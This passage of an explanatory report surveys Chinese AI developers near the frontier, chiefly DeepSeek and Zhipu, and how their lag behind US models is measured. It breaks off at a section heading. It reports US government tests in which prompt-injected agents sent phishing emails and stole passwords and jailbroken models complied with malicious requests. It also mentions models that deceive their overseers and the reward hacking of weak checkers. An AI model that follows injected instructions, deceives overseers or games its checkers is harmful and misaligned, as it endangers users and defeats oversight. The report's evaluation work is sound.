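# Chinese AI Developers Near the Frontier: How Many There Are and How Far Behind the United States

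## What the AI frontier is and how distance from it is measured

Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, train general-purpose AI models that roughly match what the best American models could do some months earlier. They do so despite US restrictions on their access to the most advanced AI chips. How many such companies there are and how far they trail matters to trade officials, investors, and anyone who hopes that safety rules for a handful of Western developers could keep AI from doing serious harm. Both figures depend heavily on how "behind" is defined.

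The *frontier* is the level of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. The *public frontier* counts only released models. At the end of 2026 three American companies set it: Anthropic with its Claude models, OpenAI with the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google with Gemini. Their order changes from month to month. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken second place (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, but *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among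 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Being at the frontier only means being ahead of other models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

### How developers make and release a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. In *pre-training*, the developer starts with random numbers and has computers adjust them over trillions of words of web pages, books and program code until the predictions are good. This takes thousands of chips and weeks or months. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per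 parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

*Post-training* is the later stages of training, which shape the model's skills and behaviour. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as solving a maths problem or fixing a bug, each attempt is scored, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Post-training produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models seem to have sped up progress across the field. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning.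 Post-training also gives developers behind the frontier a cheaper way to improve, since they can redo it on an existing model without paying for pre-training again.

*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model is controversial. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models, though several leading Chinese companies deny it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If the belief is even partly right, a follower's distance from the frontier depends in part on how easily it can access the leader's outputs.

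A closed model stays on servers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests. With *open weights*, the developer publishes the model's parameters for download, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and modify it, including by training away its safeguards. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Amazon publishes weights, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, so "open" and "Chinese" are separate categories. People often treat them as one because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

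### Points, months and chips

The plainest way to state a gap is as a difference in score. A single test wears out, because once every good model gets close to 100% it can no longer tell them apart, so researchers combine many tests into one number. Epoch AI does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the statistics behind school examinations: estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, on one scale. Roughly, the expected score of model $m$ on test $b$ is

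$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the test's difficulty and $a_b$ how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In the data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 157.3, xAI's Grok 4.6 had 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had 155.2, with overlapping margins of error. Only particular American companies were therefore ahead at that date, since xAI and Meta, two of the best-funded American developers, were about level with Moonshot, a Chinese one.

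A gap in points also depends on which tests go into the index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its Intelligence Index to version 5 in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The new version puts 60% of its weight on tests with private questions or held-out answers. A *held-out benchmark* is one whose questions are not public, so developers cannot train on them. The gap may have grown partly because Chinese developers had tuned their models for the public tests. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune for benchmarks more aggressively than others. But the update also changed the mix of subjects, and a different mix would have produced a different gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on a set of very hard academic questions where the leader scored 68%, yet it beat every other model on Terminal-Bench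 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests.

Distance is easier to grasp in months, as a *lag*, the time between a leading model reaching some level of capability and a follower reaching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates the lag from another Artificial Analysis index, built to stay comparable over time. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first closed model with an equal or higher score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because Moonshot had released nothing better. Anyone who quotes a lag therefore has to say whether it runs to the follower's release or to the present day. A follower may also reach a level before its release, since Artificial Analysis had already tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October,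 eight days before the weights came out.

The same gap in ECI points is a longer lag in months when the frontier moves more slowly. At 14 points a year, a lag of seven months is a gap of about 8 points ($14 \times 7/12 \approx 8.2$). If the frontier had kept moving at 6 points a year, a follower 8 points behind would have a lag of 16 months, the time needed to gain 8 points at that pace.

The rate does not hold from week to week either, because the frontier moves in jumps. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.0, about 7.5 points below the leading model. The first American model to reach 151 was Gemini 3 Pro, 153 days earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 10.7 points but lengthened the lag by only three days. The counting rule also slightly understates the lag, because it matches Kimi K2.6 with Gemini 3 Pro, which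 scored 153. This probably helps explain why Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models since January 2026 an average of 8 points but only four months behind the closed frontier, when 8 points would equal almost seven months at the yearly trend.

Measurement error also affects the estimated lag. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 149.4 to 152.6. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, the first American model to match it would be GPT-5, from August 2025, and the lag would be more than eight months instead of five. So claims that a lag has shrunk or grown by a month or two deserve some suspicion.

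The last way to measure the distance is by the difference in resources, above all chips. Two developers can have equally good models while one has ten times the computing power of the other. The one with more can run more experiments, start its next model sooner and serve more customers, so a gap in chips is a better indicator of next year's distance than of today's. It also makes a short lag harder to interpret. A company that stays five months behind with a tenth of the compute may be unusually efficient, it may be distilling the leader's models, or the leader may not have benefited from its extra chips yet, and test scores alone can't show which.

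### Models that the public cannot use

All these measurements cover models that outsiders can test, but developers keep other models private or restrict them to approved customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains that Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to any paying subscriber, but that organisations must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards for security and biomedical work. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, only to approved security customers.

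Other models stay entirely inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a report by the testing organisation METR on Model 4, which Anthropic uses internally. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. According to thezvi, METR estimates that AI research inside Anthropic runs about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would. The true frontier is therefore somewhere beyond the public one, and Raschka gives the same warning about his own figures. The effect on the lag is hard to determine, because private American models lengthen the real distance, private Chinese models shorten it, and outsiders can rarely see either.

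### Where "near" stops

In this report's count, a developer is *near the frontier* if one of its models is no more than twelve months behind the best public American model on independent tests. A developer's own test results do not qualify it.

The count depends on the cut-off chosen. On 1 September 2026, a model had to beat GPT-5's score of 150 on the ECI to be within twelve months of the frontier, and 156.2 to be within six. DeepSeek's model of 13 August scored 155.2, which meets the twelve-month cut-off but misses the six-month one by one point, well within the score's margin of error. With a twelve-month cut-off, measurement error seldom decides which developers count. But that cut-off can still exclude developers. Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese model has lagged by between four and fourteen months since 2023, so when the lag was longest, no Chinese developer would have qualified.

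### Export controls and correction

*Export controls* are the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to Chinese companies. They increasingly cover rented computing capacity too. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on how data centres rent capacity to Chinese customers. The controls directly affect the gap in chips, and they affect the gaps measured in scores and months only through the chip gap.

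*Correction* means noticing that AI systems are becoming dangerous and stopping or repairing them before the harm is irreversible. A *correction regime* is whatever laws, agreements or voluntary commitments people rely on to do this.

The number of capable developers matters because any developer that a warning doesn't reach can repeat an error the others have fixed. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discover that a certain training method produces models that deceive their overseers, and all three stop using it. A fourth company that never hears of the discovery, or doesn't believe it, can train the same fault into its own model some months later, and if it publishes the weights, the faulty model can't be recalled. Gul considers it a strength of Chinese AI that capability is spread across dozens of companies, because no single failure can take the country out of the race. The same spread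 makes correction harder, since each company has to hear the warning and act on it. The lag determines how much time there is to warn them. If the leaders find the fault as soon as their own models reach the dangerous level, they have seven months to warn a developer that is seven months behind, and about two months to warn one that is 64 days behind.

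## DeepSeek, and how the US government measured its lag

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that traded with computer models and therefore already owned many AI chips. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models and technical reports on how it made them.

DeepSeek became famous with R1, a reasoning model it released on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2026). OpenAI had released the first reasoning models only four months earlier and kept its method secret. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in maths and programming. DeepSeek published both the weights and the training recipe, so others could try it too. The recipe centred on reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, with training favouring solutions that score above the average of a batch. R1 showed that a Chinese developer could reproduce the newest American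 technique within months. This made Silicon Valley nervous, as Wright (2026) recalls in *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*.

DeepSeek's next major model was V4, which it released as a preview on 24 April 2026 in a large version, V4 Pro, and a small one, V4 Flash. The finished V4 Pro followed on 13 August. In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which has a new design, but it had not released the larger V4.1-Pro by 3 December. The two best-documented estimates of DeepSeek's lag both concern the April preview of V4 Pro.

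### How V4 Pro saves computation

Export controls limit the chips that DeepSeek can buy, so much of its research goes into getting more out of each one. The technique that saves the most computation is *mixture-of-experts*. A language model is a stack of layers, and every token passes through all of them. In an ordinary model, each layer contains one large block of parameters that processes every token. DeepSeek splits that block into many small ones, called experts. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro has 384 experts in each layer, plus one shared expert that always runs. In most layers, a small component called the router scores each expert for each token. Of the 384, only the six with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The model learns which tokens to send to which experts during training, without anyone assigning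 subjects to the experts.

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took about

$$6 \times 49\times10^{9} \times 33\times10^{12} \approx 9.7\times10^{24}$$

operations. A model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would have needed about 33 times as many. The saving is in arithmetic only, because all the parameters still have to sit in memory, spread over chips that constantly exchange data. A router can also fall into the habit of sending most tokens to a few favourite experts while the others sit idle. DeepSeek counters this by lowering the scores of overused experts slightly, and raising those of underused ones, when the router makes its choice. Training is also less stable. DeepSeek saw sudden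 jumps in the training error and traced them to the mixture-of-experts layers.

V4 Pro also saves on attention, the part of each layer through which a token draws on earlier text. The model stores some numbers, the *KV cache*, for every token it has processed. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every stored entry, which means a million comparisons per layer for each new token once the text is a million tokens long. AI agents that work for hours build up histories of that kind. In about half of V4 Pro's layers, DeepSeek uses a shortcut called compressed sparse attention:

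1. The layer merges the stored entries of every four tokens into one, using a weighted average whose weights it learned in training. A million entries become 250,000.
2. A small component, the indexer, estimates how relevant each merged entry is to the new token.
3. The layer runs full attention only on the 1,024 entries with the highest estimates, or 0.4% of the 250,000.
4. It adds the latest 128 tokens without compression, since nearby words usually matter most.

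The indexer's estimate for new token $t$ and merged entry $s$ is

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_h w_{t,h}\,\max(0,\;q_{t,h}\cdot k_s)$$

where $k_s$ is a short list of numbers that describes the entry, each $q_{t,h}$ is a short list that describes one kind of information the new token needs, and $w_{t,h}$ is how much that kind counts. The indexer still goes through all 250,000 entries, but it does so with four-bit numbers, which makes each comparison very cheap. The remaining layers use a cruder method. They merge 128 tokens into one entry and run attention on all of the roughly 7,800 entries that result.

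DeepSeek calculates that at a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of V3.2, its December 2025 model, even though V4 Pro uses more parameters per token. Any loss of detail from compression seems tolerable. On a test of finding specific passages in texts of that length, V4 Pro scored 83.5, between Claude Opus 4.6 (92.9) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (76.3).

### DeepSeek's own estimate

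DeepSeek estimates that V4 Pro is about three to six months behind the frontier. It bases this on standard reasoning benchmarks, where V4 Pro scored above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was five months old at the time, so the range is a reasonable estimate from those scores.

But V4 Pro does best at reasoning, which here means mostly maths and competitive programming. Its Codeforces rating, a measure of skill in programming contests, was 3,206, against 3,168 for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's own results are weaker on other tests. V4 Pro correctly answered 57.9% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified, against 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, it scored 67.9%, against 75.1% for GPT-5.4.

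The size of the gap also depends on which competing models DeepSeek chose for comparison. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, the day before V4 Pro's preview, so DeepSeek could hardly have tested against it. According to IBTimes Australia's *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?*, analysts have complained that several of DeepSeek's comparisons use older versions of its competitors' models. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which widens the gap on that test from 7 points to 15.

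### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its findings on 1 May. It judged V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with GPT-5, released in August 2025.

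Its method resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but leaves out the term for how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. The probability that a model with ability $\theta_i$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta_j$ is

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI chose this simpler formula partly because it predicted results well, and fitted it to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks.

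CAISI then rescales ability so that each 200-point increase triples the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1. A lead of $d$ points multiplies the odds by $3^{d/200}$.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. This 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are $3^{460/200}=3^{2.3}\approx 12.5$ times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it $12.5/13.5 \approx 93\%$ of the time. The difference in success rates is much smaller on easy tasks than on hard ones. When V4 Pro solves a hard task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 58% of the time, and when V4 Pro solves an easy task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time.

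CAISI converts points to months by plotting the best American and Chinese models by release date and fitting a trend line to each group. The American line runs about eight months ahead.

Statistical noise can't explain CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek. In DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro roughly equals Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months old. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800, with a 95% margin of 28 points either way. It scored Opus 4.6 at 999, a lead of 199 points, or three times the odds. V4 Pro's margin even overlaps with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that scored 749.

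The results on individual benchmarks are very uneven:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewrite a command-line program in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solve abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
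| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition maths problems | 96% | 95% | 96% |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench but by only 6 on GPQA-Diamond, partly because GPQA-Diamond is nearing saturation. Questions from public tests may also have entered training data. V4 Pro did badly on PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, which are both held-out benchmarks. But its gap was largest on the hacking challenges (CAISI estimated that score from part of the tasks), which come from a platform run by Arizona State University that others can use. Whether the questions were secret therefore probably isn't the whole explanation. V4 Pro may also be worse at long tasks that it has to carry out by itself, as DeepSeek's own Terminal-Bench figures suggest.

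### How far outsiders can check the result

One criticism of CAISI's figure is that outsiders can't check part of the test suite, because CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps the tasks private. A held-out test has to stay secret to be useful, but readers then have to trust CAISI, which belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates".

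The choice of tests also has a large effect on the measured lag. CAISI weights its five domains equally, and does the same for the benchmarks within each domain. Among the nine benchmarks in its results for V4 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 is the only one for abstract reasoning and CTF-Archive-Diamond the only one for hacking, so each counts for a fifth of the total. PortBench shares software engineering with SWE-Bench Verified, so it counts for a tenth. Half of the weight falls on these three tests, where V4 Pro trailed furthest, though the exact shares may differ because the full fit used more benchmarks. A suite with more maths would have produced a shorter lag.

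CAISI says in its defence that it committed to the suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. If so, it can't have dropped tests because V4 Pro did well on them. The suite could still have been unbalanced from the start, and outsiders have to rely on CAISI's own account of when it chose the tests.

CAISI ran the published weights on Nvidia chips it rented, using the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation probably didn't cause the low scores on other tests. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and token budget, though a model may do better with software that its developer tuned for it. DeepSeek reports 80.6% on SWE-Bench Verified with its own software, while CAISI measured 74%. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on that test tend to be lower than those of other evaluators.

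The criticism applies most strongly to PortBench, but PortBench alone probably can't account for the gap. V4 Pro scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation and is independent of CAISI.

DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates also conflict less than they appear to. V4 Pro came within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on CAISI's three maths tests, which is consistent with DeepSeek's account of the model's reasoning. CAISI's estimate of the lag is longer because it also covers software engineering, hacking and abstract puzzles. Its eight months is the better estimate of V4 Pro's overall lag, because DeepSeek's covers the model's strongest area, on tests DeepSeek chose. Epoch AI's estimate of a little over six months is for the finished, improved version of V4 Pro from August. All of these estimates put DeepSeek within the twelve months that count as near the frontier.

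### Price and security

CAISI had already evaluated three older DeepSeek models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models were also more expensive to use, despite their reputation for being cheap. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

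By 2026 the cost comparison had reversed. CAISI found only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, that was close to V4 Pro in both ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input ($1.74 per million tokens against $0.75), but less for output and about a fifth as much for input already in the cache. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so most of its input can come from the cache, where DeepSeek's compression saves money.

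The 2025 evaluation also covered security, where DeepSeek did much worse. CAISI tried to hijack AI agents by slipping malicious instructions into the material they worked on. Agents built on the updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When requests were worded to get past safeguards with a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious ones, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. CAISI's 2026 evaluation covers only capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether V4 Pro resists such attacks any better. Many people could be affected,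 since downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's first evaluation.

### V4.1 and the move to Huawei chips

V4.1-Flash takes the savings further. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model with 552 billion parameters and 40 layers split into two halves. Most of the input passes only through the lower half, which uses 8 billion parameters per token, while generating output uses both halves and 16 billion parameters per token. The layers also share parts of their cache. The main cache needs 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4 Flash needed, so the main cache for a million tokens fits in less than a gigabyte of a chip's fast memory.

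DeepSeek claims that V4.1-Flash matches closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks and can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. It concedes that the model lags in scientific work that needs expert knowledge, and that it handles images less well than the largest closed systems. In DeepSeek's tests, V4 Pro had also looked level with the American models of its day before CAISI measured it. Independent rankings of V4.1-Flash conflict, and CAISI does not seem to have published a test of any V4.1 model.

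DeepSeek trusts the smaller model enough to use it in place of its flagship. DeepSeek (2026) said at launch that from 14 September it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. On 17 October it released V4.1-Flash-1017, which it called a minor update, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. The updated model scored 77 on the programming test DeepSWE, compared with 74 for Claude Opus 5, but these are again DeepSeek's own figures, reported in Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*.

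The evidence on V4.1-Pro is thin. *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a post on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, claimed on 8 November that DeepSeek had quietly begun testing the model on some users. The post relied on a software developer who ran 50 private tasks on the service that DeepSeek still labelled V4 Pro. The service passed 32 of them, up from 24 for the August version. But if DeepSeek was still sending V4 Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, as it had announced, the developer may have tested the smaller model instead.

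By the end of 2026 DeepSeek was running its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it had not yet shown it could pre-train a large one on them. On 1 December it published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950 and said the system already handles large-scale user traffic, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper, but the release of working code makes the claim easier to believe. In DeepSeek's comparison, each Huawei chip produces output at about 42% of the rate of the Nvidia chip, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%*.

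Training is harder, because thousands of chips must work in step for weeks. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports the Shenzhen government's claim that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips had post-trained V4 Pro, which does not cover pre-training. Multiple industry sources told the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily that DeepSeek plans to train its next generation, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) cites a report by The Information that training on the new chips could begin at the end of 2026, and that Huawei engineers already work in DeepSeek's offices. Bloomberg reported in September that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of the chips for one data centre, according to DonanımHaber's *DeepSeek,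 Huawei'nin yeni yapay zekâ çiplerini tasarlamasına yardımcı oluyor*.

None of these reports shows that DeepSeek has started, and analysts at Deutsche Bank still think large-scale pre-training in China depends on foreign chips. DeepSeek may not have enough chips even for its existing customers. Its service went down for about five hours in October, and some experts blamed a lack of computing power.

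## Zhipu (Z.ai), and what post-training alone achieved

While DeepSeek gets more out of its chips through model design, Zhipu, a Beijing company that calls itself Z.ai abroad, has made much of its recent progress in post-training. Zhipu says GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, differs from its previous model only in the amount of post-training. The new model is therefore an unusually clean test of how much a developer can gain from post-training without building a new base model.

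### From a university group to the stock exchange

Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, computer science professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Zhipu in 2019, according to The Indian Express' *What is GLM-5.2, China’s latest open-weight AI model*. Chinese government funds backed the company, and Alibaba and Tencent invested early. *GLM-5.3*, a post in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives a timeline of its models. A Tsinghua group released the first GLM (General Language Model) in March 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT. A version with 130 billion parameters followed in August 2022 and a chat version in March 2023.

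In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce put Zhipu on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to supply a listed company with goods, software or technology that US export rules cover needs a licence, which the department can refuse. Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, a post on the site where developers share models, describes the listing more narrowly, as a ban on access to Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The listing doesn't stop Americans from using Zhipu's models, and American companies host them.

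Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology. It raised $558 million at a $7.1 billion valuation, according to the *GLM-5* post. The Business Times' *China’s Zhipu unveils new AI model, jolting race with DeepSeek* calls Zhipu the first major large language model developer anywhere to go public. After the listing, Tang told staff in a memo that DeepSeek had been "a wake-up call" and that the company had to return to fundamental research.

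GLM-5 followed on 11 February. It has 744 billion parameters, of which it uses 40 billion per token, and uses an attention method from DeepSeek. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 50 on its Intelligence Index, 8 points above Zhipu's previous model and higher than any earlier open-weight model. The *GLM-5* post says Zhipu trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Mo, Goh and Chen, in *La startup china Zhipu lanza un nuevo modelo de IA*, report a narrower claim from the company, that it used Chinese chips for inference (running the finished model). It is therefore unclear whether Zhipu can pre-train a large model without Nvidia.

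### GLM-5.2 and the absence of Claude Fable 5

Zhipu's release of GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026 was very well timed. The day before, the Trump administration had banned non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had responded by switching the model off for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. On the same version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 60 to Fable 5, 56 to Claude Opus 4.8, 55 to GPT-5.5 and 44 to the best earlier open-weight models. Zhipu's model was therefore fourth overall and third among those that people could use. The first comparable Western model dated from February, so Zhipu lagged by about four months. By December that level of capability was still only ten months old,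 so GLM-5.2 alone is enough for this report to count Zhipu as near the frontier.

American programmers were enthusiastic. Guillermo Rauch, head of the cloud company Vercel, wrote that he was "almost shocked" at how well GLM-5.2 coded. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, rated it "just a tick below Opus 4.8", according to Geo News (2026), though he was arguing at the time that the United States shouldn't slow its own companies down. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, GLM-5.2 overtook Anthropic's models in usage. Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion) on 22 June. The American stock market, which had fallen sharply after DeepSeek's R1, hardly moved.

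Some of the enthusiasm for GLM-5.2 came from the lack of competition while Fable 5 was under US restrictions. The US government lifted them on 30 June, and by 3 July GLM-5.2 was fifth on the index. Its performance was also less even than its rank suggests. In Zhipu's own tests, it came within a point of Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, a set of long programming projects, but scored only half as high as Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon, which includes tasks such as building a compiler. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it was about ten points behind.

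### What reinforcement learning in environments does

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, using the same base model as GLM-5.2. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* describes it as a bet that intensive post-training could substitute for a larger model. In its announcement, which Lambert quotes, Zhipu said, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." The company attributed the gains to training in more environments, on more varied tasks and with more compute.

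An *environment* is a task, a workspace in which the model can attempt it, and a way to score the result. Zhipu wanted tasks that "look less like coding exercises and more like real units of expert work", in a passage that Constellation Research quotes. Baseten, an American company that hosts models, describes one example. The model receives the software that trains an AI model, along with the computing cluster, storage and documentation that a human engineer would have. It has to find out what slows the software down and make it faster without breaking it. In a simple version of the training:

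1. The model makes several separate attempts at the task, each of which can involve hundreds of commands.
2. A checker scores each attempt, for instance by running the software to see whether it still works and how fast it is.
3. As in DeepSeek's recipe for R1, the training program makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely, and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If attempt $i$ out of $n$ earns the score $r_i$, its advantage is

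$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

and the size of the adjustment is proportional to $A_i$. Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Zhipu's own algorithm, SAO, may differ in detail, but the basic constraint is hard to avoid: a task teaches the model something only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

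The supply of environments matters so much because a model stops learning from its old tasks as it improves. The developer has to keep producing harder ones, and writing them by hand is slow. According to Baseten, Zhipu has AI agents turn patterns from real work into runnable tasks, with another agent as a judge. The checkers need as much care as the tasks, because if a checker rewards software that only appears to work, the model will learn to produce it.

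### Why this needs less pre-training compute

Zhipu trained GLM-5 on about 27 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb its pre-training took roughly

$$6\times 40\times10^{9}\times 27\times10^{12}\approx 6.5\times10^{24}$$

operations. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are about the same size. If their shared base cost about as much, GLM-5.3 saved Zhipu from spending that amount again.

Post-training also takes computation, but it starts from a much lower level. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, an attempt of 100,000 tokens therefore takes $8\times 40\times10^{9}\times10^{5}=3.2\times10^{16}$ operations. A million such attempts take $3.2\times10^{22}$, or about half a percent of the computation used in pre-training. These lengths and numbers of attempts are only illustrative, and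 the calculation leaves out the computers that run the checkers. Even twenty times as much computation would be only about a tenth of what a new base model needs. Separate groups of chips can also generate attempts independently, which suits a company that can't assemble one very large cluster.

The base model limits what post-training can achieve, however, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. If the base model lacks the knowledge to solve a task even once, reinforcement learning has no successful attempts to strengthen.

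### What Zhipu gained

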